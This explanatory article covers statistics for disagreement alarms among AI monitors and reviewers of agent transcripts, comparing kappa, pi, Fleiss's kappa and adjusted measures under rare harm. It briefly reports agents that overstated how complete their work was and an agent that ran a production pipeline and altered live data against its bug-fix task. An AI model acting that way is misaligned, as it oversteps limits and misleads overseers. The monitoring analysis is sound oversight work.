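# How disagreement alarms in AI oversight should allow for expected disagreement

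## What is a disagreement alarm, and why does it go off when nothing is wrong?

A disagreement alarm is a rule for overseeing AI systems that applies when two or more reviewers reach different verdicts on the same case. Either the case goes to a further reviewer, or someone checks whether the reviewers still work as they should. The reviewers may be AI models, people or a mixture. The rule appeals to overseers because they don't know in advance which of an AI system's actions are harmful, but they can see whether two verdicts match. However, competent reviewers also disagree when nothing is wrong, and across a large set of mostly harmless cases, these ordinary disagreements can run into the thousands.

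### What monitors, judges and human reviewers do

AI developers increasingly rely on agents for their own internal work. Agents are AI models that carry out tasks by running commands and editing files. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes how companies check that work afterwards. Separate AI models read transcripts of what the agents did and flag whatever looks suspicious. Human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is concerning and decide how to respond.

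The models that do this reading are called monitors. Some give a plain yes or no. Others give a severity score, and whoever runs the system chooses the score that triggers a flag, say 7 or more on a scale from 1 to 10. A judge is also an AI model, but it grades outputs against a rubric, usually in an evaluation. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, for instance, a judge read transcripts of coding sessions and returned a yes or no on whether the agent had presented its work as more complete, or better checked, than the transcript suggested. "Rater" covers monitors, judges and people.

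OpenAI runs a monitoring system that can stop an agent's conversation if the agent may have misread its instructions while, for example, transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. According to the system's developer documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, a flag means that the agent's actions need review. It does not establish that the user broke a policy or that the agent went against instructions. The documentation adds that the system can both miss problems and flag legitimate work. OpenAI's help page for users, *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, likewise says that a paused chat does not necessarily mean the agent made a mistake.

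A split is a case where at least two raters give different verdicts. It shows only that one rater asked for a review and another did not, so it establishes no more than a flag does.

### Escalating every split

Escalation means sending a case to a further, usually more expensive, reviewer. The simplest disagreement alarm escalates every split. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) used this kind in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* to study 249 cases in which a coding agent submitted an engineering program that then failed an independent test. They wanted to know what the agent's own checks had lacked. Three AI judges read each case, and each picked every label that applied from a list of six kinds of checking failure, plus one label for no checking at all and one for anything else. If the three sets of labels matched, the classification stood. If they differed at all, a fourth model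 read the original material together with the judges' labels and reasons, under instructions not to decide by majority vote. The judges were unanimous on 104 cases, and the other 145, or 58%, went to the fourth model.

Part of that 58% comes from the form of the rule. Three judges who each answer effectively eight yes-or-no questions have many chances to differ, and a single differing label counts as a disagreement. But simpler questions also produce more disagreements than people want to read. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, a 2026 study of hallucination detection, compared the verdicts of two AI models with the label already in the dataset. The researchers sent cases without three-way agreement to two human adjudicators and capped the number of those cases at 100.

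Both of these alarms concern a single case. Overseers can also track the weekly share of cases on which raters disagree and raise an alarm when it climbs. A single-case alarm leads overseers to recheck a transcript, while a rate alarm leads them to recheck the raters or the material being rated.

### Why sound raters differ

Some cases are ambiguous. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy against "offensive language" that leaves open whether someone may quote such language for teaching. Two careful raters can disagree about this, and the remedy is a clearer policy.

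Other disagreements come from differences in values. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. The raters were divided, for example, over a request to name the objects that academic papers most often document in cases of self-harm. People who had experienced more online abuse tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people tended to give lower ones. These kinds of traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, compared with 27% for features of the requests, so most disagreement should not be attributed to who the rater is. Oesterling and colleagues also note that ambiguity is hard to separate from differences in values, because clarifying a policy often means choosing whose values it should follow.

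Raters also differ in strictness, meaning how readily they flag or give a high severity score. (The statistics literature calls this difference "bias".) *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had 16 models score 2,904 transcripts of coding agents. In one transcript, the agent saved a website token to a configuration file after correctly noting that tokens of this type are public by design. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored this 1 out of 10. GPT-5.5 scored it 7, although the GPT models acknowledged that the token carried little privilege. The two models agreed on the facts and differed only in how much weight they gave them.

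A cut-off can also make models disagree when their scores are close. Another agent in the Apollo dataset was told to fix a bug and write tests, but instead ran a full production pipeline and changed live data in ways that were hard to reverse. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored this 6 and GPT-5.5 scored it 7, so with a cut-off of 7 they disagree over a one-point difference. In the website token case, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 1 and GPT-5.4's score of 5 are four points apart, but they count as agreement under the same cut-off because both are below it.

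Finally, one model can disagree with itself. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models judge which of two answers was better for each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its majority verdict on the same question, and some inconsistency remained when Yagubyan set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. The answers were deliberately close in quality and their order varied between runs, so the figure probably overstates the inconsistency in clear-cut cases. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), even the most consistent of three judges on one benchmark gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, cite work in which human annotators also answered inconsistently about a quarter of the time.

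Any measure based only on the verdicts cannot show which of these causes produced a given split. Wawer and Chudziak (2026) make this point in *Knowing When to Escalate* about AI content moderators, whose disagreement may come from competing values, gaps in knowledge, missing context, sensitivity to prompt wording or random variation.

Xu and Jurgens separate systematic from random sources of disagreement, and both produce fairly predictable rates of disagreement over many transcripts. If one monitor is stricter than another, the two will disagree on roughly the same share of transcripts every week, as long as the transcripts stay similar. Random variation also averages out to a steady share, even though nobody can predict which transcripts it will affect. Overseers can therefore measure the ordinary rate of disagreement and allow for it when they set a rate alarm.

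### What the alarm should catch

A disagreement alarm is meant to catch, among other things, a rater's error. In the production-pipeline case, Apollo's reference score was 8, but Sonnet 4.6 gave a 2 because the fix was correct and the run finished without errors. An overseer who relied on Sonnet 4.6 alone would have missed the incident, whereas a second monitor's score of 7 would have revealed the discrepancy. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), a study of AI models that sort research papers for literature reviews, goes further and says that cases where models disagree are guaranteed to contain a misclassification. This guarantee holds if every case has one right answer, but not for cases that are ambiguous or depend on values, where both verdicts may be defensible.

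The other target is a change in the system. A developer may reword a monitor's prompt or replace the model behind it, or the agents may start on a new kind of work that the monitors handle badly. Even small changes can matter. When Yagubyan reworded the judges' prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested. A shift in the rate of splits might reveal such a change, but a single split would not, since it could have an innocent cause.

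### Two monitors and 100,000 transcripts

In a hypothetical example with round numbers, two monitors each read the same 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 are harmful, a prevalence of 0.1%. Each monitor has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of the harmful transcripts, and a specificity of 98%, meaning it leaves 98% of the harmless ones unflagged.

The example also assumes that the monitors' errors are independent given the truth. Among harmful transcripts, one monitor's miss does not make the other's more likely, and the same is true of false flags among harmless transcripts. Real monitors' errors are often correlated, meaning that they occur on the same cases more often than the monitors' separate error rates imply. Apollo Research found correlations of up to 0.78 between the scoring errors of models in the Claude family. At the same error rates, correlated errors would produce fewer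 splits than in the example.

Independence lets the probabilities multiply. On a harmful transcript, both monitors flag with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and neither does with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Exactly one flags with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, where the 2 is there because either monitor may be the one that flags. On a harmless transcript the corresponding figures are 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604 and 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0392. Multiplying by 100 and by 99,900 gives the expected counts, rounded to whole transcripts:

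| | Both flag | Exactly one flags | Neither flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 64 | 32 | 4 | 100 |
| Harmless | 40 | 3,916 | 95,944 | 99,900 |
| All | 104 | 3,948 | 95,948 | 100,000 |

A rule that escalates every split would send 3,948 transcripts to another reviewer, and all but 32 of them are harmless. At ten minutes each, reading them would take about 658 hours.

"Nothing is wrong" here means that both monitors are performing exactly as specified and nothing about the system has changed. Every split does contain one mistaken verdict, because every transcript in the example is either harmful or harmless. But two monitors of this quality normally produce this many splits, so an overseer who took the number as a sign of trouble would be looking for a fault that does not exist.

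### Two meanings of "expected disagreement"

To allow for expected disagreement, an overseer has to settle what "expected" means, and two quite different quantities go by that name.

Chance-expected disagreement is how often two raters would disagree if each kept its own rate of flagging but their flags were unrelated. In the example, each monitor flags 80 harmful and 1,998 harmless transcripts, which is 2,078 of 100,000, or 2.078%. If both flagged at random at this rate, the probability that the first would flag a given transcript and the second would not is 0.02078 × 0.97922. Doubling this to include the reverse case and multiplying by 100,000 gives 4,070 expected disagreements.

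Baseline disagreement is the disagreement that working raters show on ordinary cases. Here it is 3,948.

The two numbers are close even though the monitors are much better than a lottery, because harm is so rare that false flags on harmless transcripts make up most of both totals. Each monitor finds 80 of the 100 harmful transcripts, while a lottery at this rate would pick out about 2.

Kappa, the best-known family of agreement statistics, compares how often raters disagree with how often they would disagree by chance. Raters score 0 if the two rates are the same and 1 if they never disagree. This is useful to a researcher who wants to know whether raters agree more than they would by chance. An alarm should instead compare disagreement with the baseline, because its owner wants to know whether the raters disagree more than they did when nothing was wrong.

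Comparing splits with the number expected by chance can hide a fault that a comparison with the baseline reveals. If the second monitor's specificity falls from 98% to 95%, it flags 5% of harmless transcripts, and splits rise from 3,948 to 6,825. This 73% increase is obvious against the baseline. But the number expected by chance depends on the monitors' own flagging rates, and the faulty monitor now flags far more often, so that number also rises, from 4,070 to 6,942. The pair still agrees slightly more often than unrelated raters would, much as it did before the fault.

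A fixed limit on kappa can just as easily set off an alarm when nothing is wrong. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a protocol for researchers who label texts with AI models, recommends escalation or a change of design when kappa falls below 0.4. That may make sense when the categories are of similar size. But the two monitors in the example would fall far below this limit from the first batch onward, even when working perfectly, because they disagree 3,948 times, close to the 4,070 expected by chance.

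Chance-expected disagreement has the practical advantage that anyone can compute it from the flagging rates alone. The baseline takes more work because, in practice, overseers do not know the exact sensitivity and specificity of their monitors. They have to count how often the raters disagreed on transcripts like those the alarm will cover, over a period when there is good reason to think the raters were working properly.

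## How do kappa statistics correct agreement for chance?

Suppose one of the two monitors in the running example breaks and stops flagging anything. The other still flags 2,078 of the 100,000 transcripts, so the two disagree on those and agree on the remaining 97.9%. They agreed on 96.05% when both worked, so the share of matching verdicts has risen even though one monitor has failed.

*Cohen's Kappa*, a University of York teaching note by J. M. Bland (2008), shows the same weakness with invented data. Observer A says "yes" to 20 of 100 cases. Observer B also says "yes" to 20 cases, ten of which are the same as A's, so the two agree on 80 of the 100. Observer C says "no" to every case and also agrees with A on 80. Even observer D, whose 20 "yes" answers are unrelated to A's, agrees with A on 68.

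Raw agreement needs a correction for the matches that unrelated raters would produce by chance. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed the best-known correction, kappa, in 1960.

### Cohen's kappa

Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, work through a small example. Two people, A and B, each sort the same 100 utterances from a dialogue into statements and requests for information:

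| | A: statement | A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 50 = 70 utterances, so the observed agreement is 0.70. To find the expected agreement, Cohen imagined two raters who use each label as often as A and B do, but whose verdicts are independent. A says "statement" 30% of the time and B 40%, so they would both say it with probability 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12. They would both say "request" with probability 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42. The expected agreement is the sum, 0.54.

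Perfect raters would score 1, which leaves 0.46 of possible agreement above chance. A and B achieved 0.16 of it, and kappa is the ratio of the two:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.35

In the York note, observers A and B have a kappa of 0.375. A has a kappa of 0 with both C, who always says "no", and D, whose answers are unrelated to A's. A negative kappa means that two raters disagree more often than they would if their answers were unrelated.

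The same formula also works in terms of disagreement, which is more convenient for an alarm. Observed disagreement is 1 minus observed agreement, and expected disagreement is 1 minus expected agreement. The top of the fraction above is therefore expected disagreement minus observed disagreement, and the bottom is expected disagreement. Dividing through gives:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement) = 1 − (0.30 / 0.46) = 0.35

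So a kappa of 0.35 means that the two people disagree 65% as often as unrelated raters with the same habits would.

### Two good monitors with a kappa of 0.03

For the two monitors, the calculation starts from these counts:

| | Observed | If the monitors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 104 | 43 |
| Only the first flags | 1,974 | 2,035 |
| Only the second flags | 1,974 | 2,035 |
| Neither flags | 95,948 | 95,887 |

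Each monitor flags 2.078% of transcripts, so the expected agreement is 0.02078² + 0.97922² = 0.9593. The observed agreement is 0.9605. Kappa is (0.9605 − 0.9593) / (1 − 0.9593), or about 0.03. Kappa is also 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected splits, which is 1 − 3,948 / 4,070, again about 0.03.

This kappa is surprisingly low for monitors this good. They both flag 104 of the same transcripts, whereas unrelated monitors would share about 43, and random variation would almost never produce an excess that large. Yet their kappa is barely above 0, which is what a working monitor scores with a broken one. If the two monitors never flagged the same transcript, there would be 4,156 splits and kappa would be −0.02, only 0.05 below their actual score.

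Monitors can score this low without being faulty. Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, gives equations for calculating kappa from prevalence, sensitivity and specificity alone, so the example's kappa of 0.03 can be calculated before any monitor is run. The low score is related to the rarity of harm, but it may depend on how Cohen defines chance agreement, which is worth checking first.

### Scott's pi

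William Scott published an earlier correction, pi, in 1955. It differs from kappa only in how it calculates the agreement expected from unrelated raters. Kappa uses each rater's own rate, whereas pi pools both raters' verdicts and uses a single rate. In the dialogue example, A says "statement" 30% of the time and B 40%, so the pooled rate is 35%. The expected agreement is then 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545, and pi is 0.341, compared with 0.348 for kappa.

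In the running example, pi is also 0.03, because both monitors flag at the same rate and pooling their rates changes nothing.

Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi differ when one rater flags more often than the other, as when the second monitor's specificity falls to 95%. Scott's method then gives 6,897 expected splits, based on a pooled flagging rate of about 3.58%, while Cohen's gives 6,942. There are 6,825 observed splits, so kappa is 0.017 and pi is 0.010. Pi can never exceed kappa, as Artstein and Poesio point out, and the two are equal only if both raters use each category at the same rate.

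Statisticians disagree about how to define chance agreement. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that Cohen's kappa includes the raters' differing habits in its baseline, so systematic disagreement can raise the score. Artstein and Poesio see two legitimate questions, one about chance agreement between the particular raters who produced the data, which kappa addresses, and one about chance agreement between arbitrary raters, which pi addresses.

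On that reading, kappa suits two fixed monitors, and pi suits interchangeable human reviewers on a rota. But Hayes and Krippendorff's objection matters in oversight, because a monitor's drift towards strictness is one of the faults an overseer hopes to notice. The choice of method matters little for an alarm, however, because the two methods differ by only 45 expected splits in the example, while the fault adds 2,877 observed ones.

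### Fleiss's kappa for larger panels

Cohen's formula covers two raters. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) reviews the many extensions that followed. The most familiar is Joseph Fleiss's 1971 version, which works for any fixed number of raters. With three or more raters, some may agree on a case while others dissent, so Fleiss counted the pairs of raters who agreed.

Data from Falkowski and colleagues (1980), which the University of York note reprints, show how this works. Ten practitioners of transactional analysis, a school of psychotherapy, watched recordings of patients talking with their families. Each classified 40 statements as coming from an "adult", a "parent" or a "child". The steps, which Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories*, set out in general form, are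 these:

1. For each case, find the share of rater pairs that agree. Ten raters form 45 pairs. On statement 38, nine analysts said "child" and one said "parent". The nine form 36 agreeing pairs, so agreement on that statement is 36/45 = 0.80. On statement 15, four said "adult", four "parent" and two "child", which makes 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 agreeing pairs and an agreement of 0.29.
2. Average these figures over all cases. Over the 40 statements the average is 0.636, and this is the observed agreement.
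3. Pool every verdict to find the share of each category. Of the 400 verdicts, 21.5% were "adult", 34% "parent" and 44.5% "child". Two unrelated raters drawing on these shares would agree with probability 0.215² + 0.34² + 0.445² = 0.360, and this is the expected agreement.

Fleiss's kappa is then (0.636 − 0.360) / (1 − 0.360) = 0.43.

Because of the pooling in the third step, Fleiss's kappa is an extension of Scott's pi. Artstein and Poesio say the name has caused much confusion, since researchers often report Fleiss's statistic as if it were the many-rater form of Cohen's kappa. Cohen's kappa has its own many-rater form, so anyone comparing two reported "kappas" for panels of monitors needs to know which formula each team used.

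Fleiss's calculation also uses only the number of verdicts in each category, not who gave them. If one of five monitors starts behaving oddly, the overall figure doesn't show which one. An overseer would have to compare the monitors pair by pair to find it.

### Why larger panels produce more splits

The ten analysts were unanimous on only eight of the 40 statements. A rule that escalates every split would send the other 32, or 80%, to another reviewer, including both statement 38, where one analyst dissented, and statement 15, where the panel had no majority.

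Part of that 80% is due to the number of analysts. If each rater flags 2% of cases independently, a panel of three is unanimous when all three leave a case unflagged (0.98³, or 94.12%) or all three flag it (0.02³, or 0.0008%). It splits on the remaining 5.9%. Other panel sizes follow in the same way:

| Raters | Pairs of raters | Cases with any dissent | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3.9% | 3.9% |
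| 3 | 3 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 10 | 9.6% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 45 | 18.3% | 3.9% |

The raters are equally accurate in every row. A panel of ten splits on nearly five times as many cases as a panel of two because more raters have a chance to dissent. If the raters' errors were correlated, the number of split cases would grow more slowly with panel size.

The same thing happens in the running example if the overseer adds a third monitor of the same quality, with errors independent of the others'. The number of split transcripts rises from 3,948 to 5,922, which at ten minutes each increases the reading time from 658 hours to 987. Fleiss's kappa stays at 0.03 because the average agreement between pairs of monitors is still 96.05%. Hayes and Krippendorff require that any good measure of agreement among several raters not depend on the number of raters.

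A count of cases with any dissent doesn't meet that requirement. It may still be the right count for planning, since it determines how many transcripts someone has to read. But a 6% split rate among three monitors and a 4% rate between two don't show that the three agree less. An overseer who adds a monitor needs to measure the baseline again or switch to the share of disagreeing pairs. The problem can also arise by accident, for example if one of three monitors times out on some transcripts and leaves only two verdicts.

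### A property of the set, not of the case

Fleiss's first step gives each case its own agreement score. But the correction for chance depends on how often raters use each category across the whole set, so kappa can be calculated only for the set. In the running example, the kappa of 0.03 applies to all 3,948 splits together, including the 32 that involve real harm, so an overseer cannot use it to decide whether to escalate a particular split. Gwet calls such coefficients summary measures, meant to give a broad picture of how well raters agree. Bland likewise warns that kappa is hard to interpret in terms of the precision of a single observation.

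Kappa also depends on the cases and the question as much as on the raters. In the York note, schoolchildren answered six questions about smoking and coughing, once on a form and once in an interview. Kappa between the two sets of answers was 0.82 for whether they smoked now, 0.62 for morning cough in the past two weeks, and 0.10 for coughing by day or night since Christmas. Kappa is useful here because it shows which questions the children answered unreliably. The developer of a monitor could compare the rules in a harm policy in the same way and rewrite those with the lowest scores. The comparison would be fair only between rules that raters apply about equally often, since kappa also changes with how common a category is.

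### "Moderate" and "substantial" agreement

Reports of kappa often attach a word to the number. Most of these words come from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, who proposed the following scale:

| Label | Range of kappa |
|---|---|
| Almost perfect | 0.81 to 1 |
| Substantial | 0.61 to 0.80 |
| Moderate | 0.41 to 0.60 |
| Fair | 0.21 to 0.40 |
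| Slight | 0 to 0.20 |
| Poor | Any negative value |

Landis and Koch labelled ranges of kappa to keep the wording consistent in their paper's example, in which two neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis from patients' records on a four-point scale from "certain" to "doubtful". They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". The neurologists agreed on 64 of 149 patients from Winnipeg, which gives a kappa of 0.21 and the label "fair". If one neurologist had changed a single matching diagnosis from "certain" to "probable", kappa would have been 0.20 and the label "slight".

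Other scales use different labels and boundaries. In the York version, values below 0.20 are "poor" and values above 0.80 are "very good". Fleiss's scale has a band from 0.40 to 0.75, which the handbook chapter *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients* criticises as too wide to be helpful. Computational linguists have often treated 0.67 as the minimum for usable data. But Artstein and Poesio report that kappa and pi for the same data can fall on opposite sides of that threshold, so whether the data pass can depend on the choice of formula.

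Fixed labels also don't account for how much data a score is based on. Answers from 94 children about whether they had ever smoked gave a kappa of 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.67 to 0.93, which covers both "substantial" and "almost perfect". According to the *Benchmarking* chapter, a "moderate" kappa of 0.50 from two raters sorting ten cases into two categories is not statistically distinguishable from 0. In the chapter's simulations, purely random ratings could receive the label "excellent". The chapter recommends taking the margin of error into account and reporting the highest label that the true value reaches with at least 95% probability.

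That remedy would protect an overseer who tests two monitors on a few dozen transcripts, but it would not make the labels suitable for setting an alarm. In Bland's view, what counts as good agreement depends on what the ratings are for, but Landis and Koch's scale uses the same cutoffs for every purpose. It labels agreement "slight" both for the two working monitors, whose kappa is 0.03, and for the pair in which one monitor has stopped flagging anything, whose kappa is exactly 0.

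## How do rare events and unequal strictness distort kappa?

Two pairs of raters can agree on the same share of cases and still have very different kappas. In 1990 the medical researchers Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two reasons for this. For the same share of agreement, kappa is lower when one verdict is much more common than the other, which statisticians call the prevalence paradox, and higher when the raters differ in strictness, which they call the bias paradox.

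### When one verdict is rare

Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, set out examples of both. In the first comparison, two raters answer yes or no on 100 cases, and only the mix of answers changes:

| | Even mix | Mostly yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 40 | 80 |
| Only the first says yes | 9 | 10 |
| Only the second says yes | 6 | 5 |
| Both say no | 45 | 5 |
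| First rater's total of yes answers | 49 | 90 |
| Second rater's total of yes answers | 46 | 85 |
| Observed agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 78% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.32 |

Both columns contain 15 disagreements. With an even mix of yes and no answers, unrelated raters would disagree on about 50 cases, so 15 is a large improvement. When nearly every answer is yes, unrelated raters would disagree on only 22, so 15 is a much smaller improvement.

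In a more extreme case from the same paper, the raters both say yes to 90 of 100 cases and disagree on the other ten, with each saying yes to five of them. They agree 90% of the time, but raters who answered independently and each said yes 95% of the time would be expected to agree 90.5% of the time, so kappa is −0.05.

*Effects of prevalence on observer agreement* (Burn, Pritchard and Whay, 2008) gives a real example of this problem. Five observers and their trainer assessed 80 working donkeys in India. The trainer found no heat stress in any of them, and every observer agreed with the trainer on at least 98% of the animals, yet the kappa for heat stress was 0. No observer could have scored higher, because kappa cannot rise above 0 when one rater gives every case the same verdict.

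### When raters differ in strictness

In the bias paradox, agreement stays at 60% and the raters' habits change:

| | Similar strictness | Different strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45 | 25 |
| Only the first says yes | 15 | 35 |
| Only the second says yes | 25 | 5 |
| Both say no | 15 | 35 |
| First rater's total of yes answers | 60 | 60 |
| Second rater's total of yes answers | 70 | 30 |
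| Observed agreement | 60% | 60% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 54% | 46% |
| Kappa | 0.13 | 0.26 |

Both pairs agree on 60% of cases, but the pair that differs more in strictness gets twice the kappa. Raters who independently say yes to 60% and 30% of cases will often disagree by chance. This lowers expected agreement, so the same observed agreement gives a higher kappa.

Part of the gap comes from prevalence, since yes and no answers are also more evenly mixed in the right-hand column. Shankar and Bangdiwala give another pair of tables that isolates the effect of unequal strictness. In both, the raters agree on 40 yes answers and 20 no answers. Kappa is 0.17 if each rater says yes 60 times, and 0.24 if one says yes 75 times and the other 45. Warrens (2010) proved in *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* that, for a fixed level of agreement, kappa is lower when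 raters say yes at similar rates.

Hayes and Krippendorff object to kappa because of this effect, which is small when flags are rare. Prevalence distorts kappa much more in the running example.

### Balanced test sets and rare harm

Teams often validate monitors on test sets with similar numbers of harmful and harmless cases, because a random sample of real transcripts would contain hardly any harm. The table below applies the two monitors, with unchanged sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 98%, to sets of 100,000 transcripts with different shares of harm:

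| Share harmful | Harmful transcripts each monitor flags | Harmless transcripts each monitor flags | Splits | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 1,000 | 17,960 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 8,000 | 1,800 | 6,728 | 0.62 |
| 1% | 800 | 1,980 | 4,201 | 0.22 |
| 0.1% | 80 | 1,998 | 3,948 | 0.03 |

Kappa barely changes between 50% and 10%, then drops sharply once false flags outnumber true ones. The monitors share most of their true flags but few of their false ones, so their flags overlap less as false flags increase.

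A team that measured a kappa of 0.63 on a balanced test set and 0.03 in deployment might conclude that its monitors had broken, when only the mix of transcripts had changed. The split rate also changes, from 18% on the test set to 3.9% in deployment. If the team used 18% as its baseline, it would miss a drop in the second monitor's specificity to 95%, which would raise the deployed split rate to only 6.8%.

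In *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*, Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens (2015) warn against this practice. They discuss a hospital study in which four physicians examined each of 24 patients for a chest sign, with a kappa of 0.50. Physicians with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 93% would get that kappa if 10% of patients had the sign. If only 1% had it, equally skilled physicians would get a kappa of 0.10. Erdmann and colleagues therefore insist on a random sample from the population where raters will work, and they criticise several papers that recommend balanced samples, including Feinstein and Cicchetti's.

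A random sample can also be too small to estimate kappa precisely when positive cases are rare. In simulations by Erdmann and colleagues, two raters with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity each judged 200 cases, of which about 1% were positive. The standard error of kappa was 0.22, so an estimate could be off by 0.4. If only 0.1% of transcripts were harmful, a random sample of 200 would usually contain none.

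Erdmann and colleagues recommend measuring sensitivity and specificity instead of kappa when someone can establish the right answer for each case. A balanced set works for this if its harmful cases are about as hard to spot as real ones. A team can then calculate how many splits to expect at the prevalence in deployment.

The calculation needs a precise figure for specificity, though. Suppose a test set includes 500 harmless transcripts and each monitor wrongly flags ten. Each monitor's true rate of false flags could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.1% to 3.6%. If both monitors were at the same end of that range, the expected number of splits in 100,000 transcripts would be about 2,200 at the low end or about 7,000 at the high end. The specificity fault produces 6,825 splits, which is within this range. Counting splits on a large random sample from deployment is safer and doesn't require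 labeled transcripts.

### Adjusted kappa

Ted Byrt, Janet Bishop and John Carlin proposed in 1993 that researchers report two indices alongside kappa. *Reliability/cate/Kappa Variations*, an online statistics reference, works through their method. Both indices range from 0 to 1 once the sign is dropped:

- The prevalence index is the number of cases where both raters say yes minus the number where both say no, divided by the total.
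- The bias index is the number of cases where only the first rater says yes minus the number where only the second does, divided by the total.

Byrt and his colleagues also proposed a version of kappa with both influences removed. They replaced the two kinds of agreement with their average, did the same for the two kinds of disagreement, and calculated kappa from the result. Expected agreement is then always 50%, which reduces the formula to:

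adjusted kappa = 2 × observed agreement − 1

The usual name for it is PABAK, for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa. Ordinary kappa follows from these three quantities:

kappa = (adjusted kappa + bias index² − prevalence index²) / (1 + bias index² − prevalence index²)

In the "mostly yes" example, adjusted kappa is 0.70, the bias index 0.05 and the prevalence index 0.75. The formula gives an ordinary kappa of (0.70 + 0.0025 − 0.5625) / (1 + 0.0025 − 0.5625), or 0.32. The even mix also has an adjusted kappa of 0.70, but its prevalence index is only 0.05, so its ordinary kappa is 0.70 too.

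For the two monitors, adjusted kappa is 2 × 0.9605 − 1 = 0.92. The bias index is 0 because both flag equally often, and the prevalence index is 0.96. The indices explain why kappa is so low, but adjusted kappa only rescales raw agreement. Despite its name, it still depends on prevalence because raw agreement does, and on the half-harmful test set it is 0.64.

A high adjusted kappa can therefore hide poor agreement on the rare verdict. *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data* compared two sources of hospital data on 32 medical conditions, many of them uncommon. Adjusted kappa ranged from 0.72 to 0.99, while ordinary kappa went as low as 0.20.

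### Positive and negative agreement

Cicchetti and Feinstein's remedy was to report agreement separately for each verdict. Positive agreement is twice the number of cases that both raters flag, divided by the sum of that doubled number and the number of cases that only one rater flags. Negative agreement is the same calculation for cases that neither flags.

In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) describe two examiners who checked the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit for breeding. Both said yes to 52 dogs and no to one, and they disagreed on seven. Their agreement was 88%, but their kappa was only 0.18. Agreement was 0.94 on "yes" and 0.22 on "no", so the examiners rarely agreed on which dogs to exclude. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the data so that the examiners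 shared 27 yes answers and 26 no answers, and still disagreed on seven dogs, kappa rose to 0.77.

In the running example, positive agreement is 208 / (208 + 3,948) = 0.05, and negative agreement is 0.98. Because the monitors flag equally often, when one flags a transcript, the other does so only 5% of the time. Positive agreement also needs a baseline, because 0.05 looks very poor until it is compared with the 0.02 that unrelated monitors would score.

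The next table applies each measure to three faults in the second monitor:

| | Both work | Specificity falls to 95% | Sensitivity falls to 40% | Stops flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits | 3,948 | 6,825 | 3,972 | 2,078 |
| Transcripts both flag | 104 | 164 | 72 | 0 |
| Kappa | 0.030 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Adjusted kappa | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Positive agreement | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0 |
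| Negative agreement | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Bias index | 0 | 0.030 | 0.0004 | 0.021 |

Adjusted kappa goes up when a monitor stops working. The bias index is the clearest sign that a monitor flags too much or not at all, and an overseer can calculate it from the two flagging totals alone.

A loss of sensitivity is the most dangerous of these faults and the hardest to detect. The second monitor now misses 60 harmful transcripts instead of 20, but the number of splits rises by only 24, which is well within random variation. The overlap in flags shows the change more clearly. It falls from 104 transcripts to 72, and positive agreement and kappa fall with it.

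### Strictness as a threshold

The bias index measures how far apart two raters' flagging rates are, but a gap can arise in more than one way. In *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement*, Uebersax (1987) analysed medical diagnosis with signal detection theory, which describes how people and instruments pick out a signal from background noise. Every case has some level of severity, and the probability that a rater flags it rises with severity, which Uebersax plotted as a curve. For simplicity he gave all raters the same curve, but the theory also covers raters who differ. A stricter monitor has a lower threshold for flagging, so its curve starts to rise at a lower severity.

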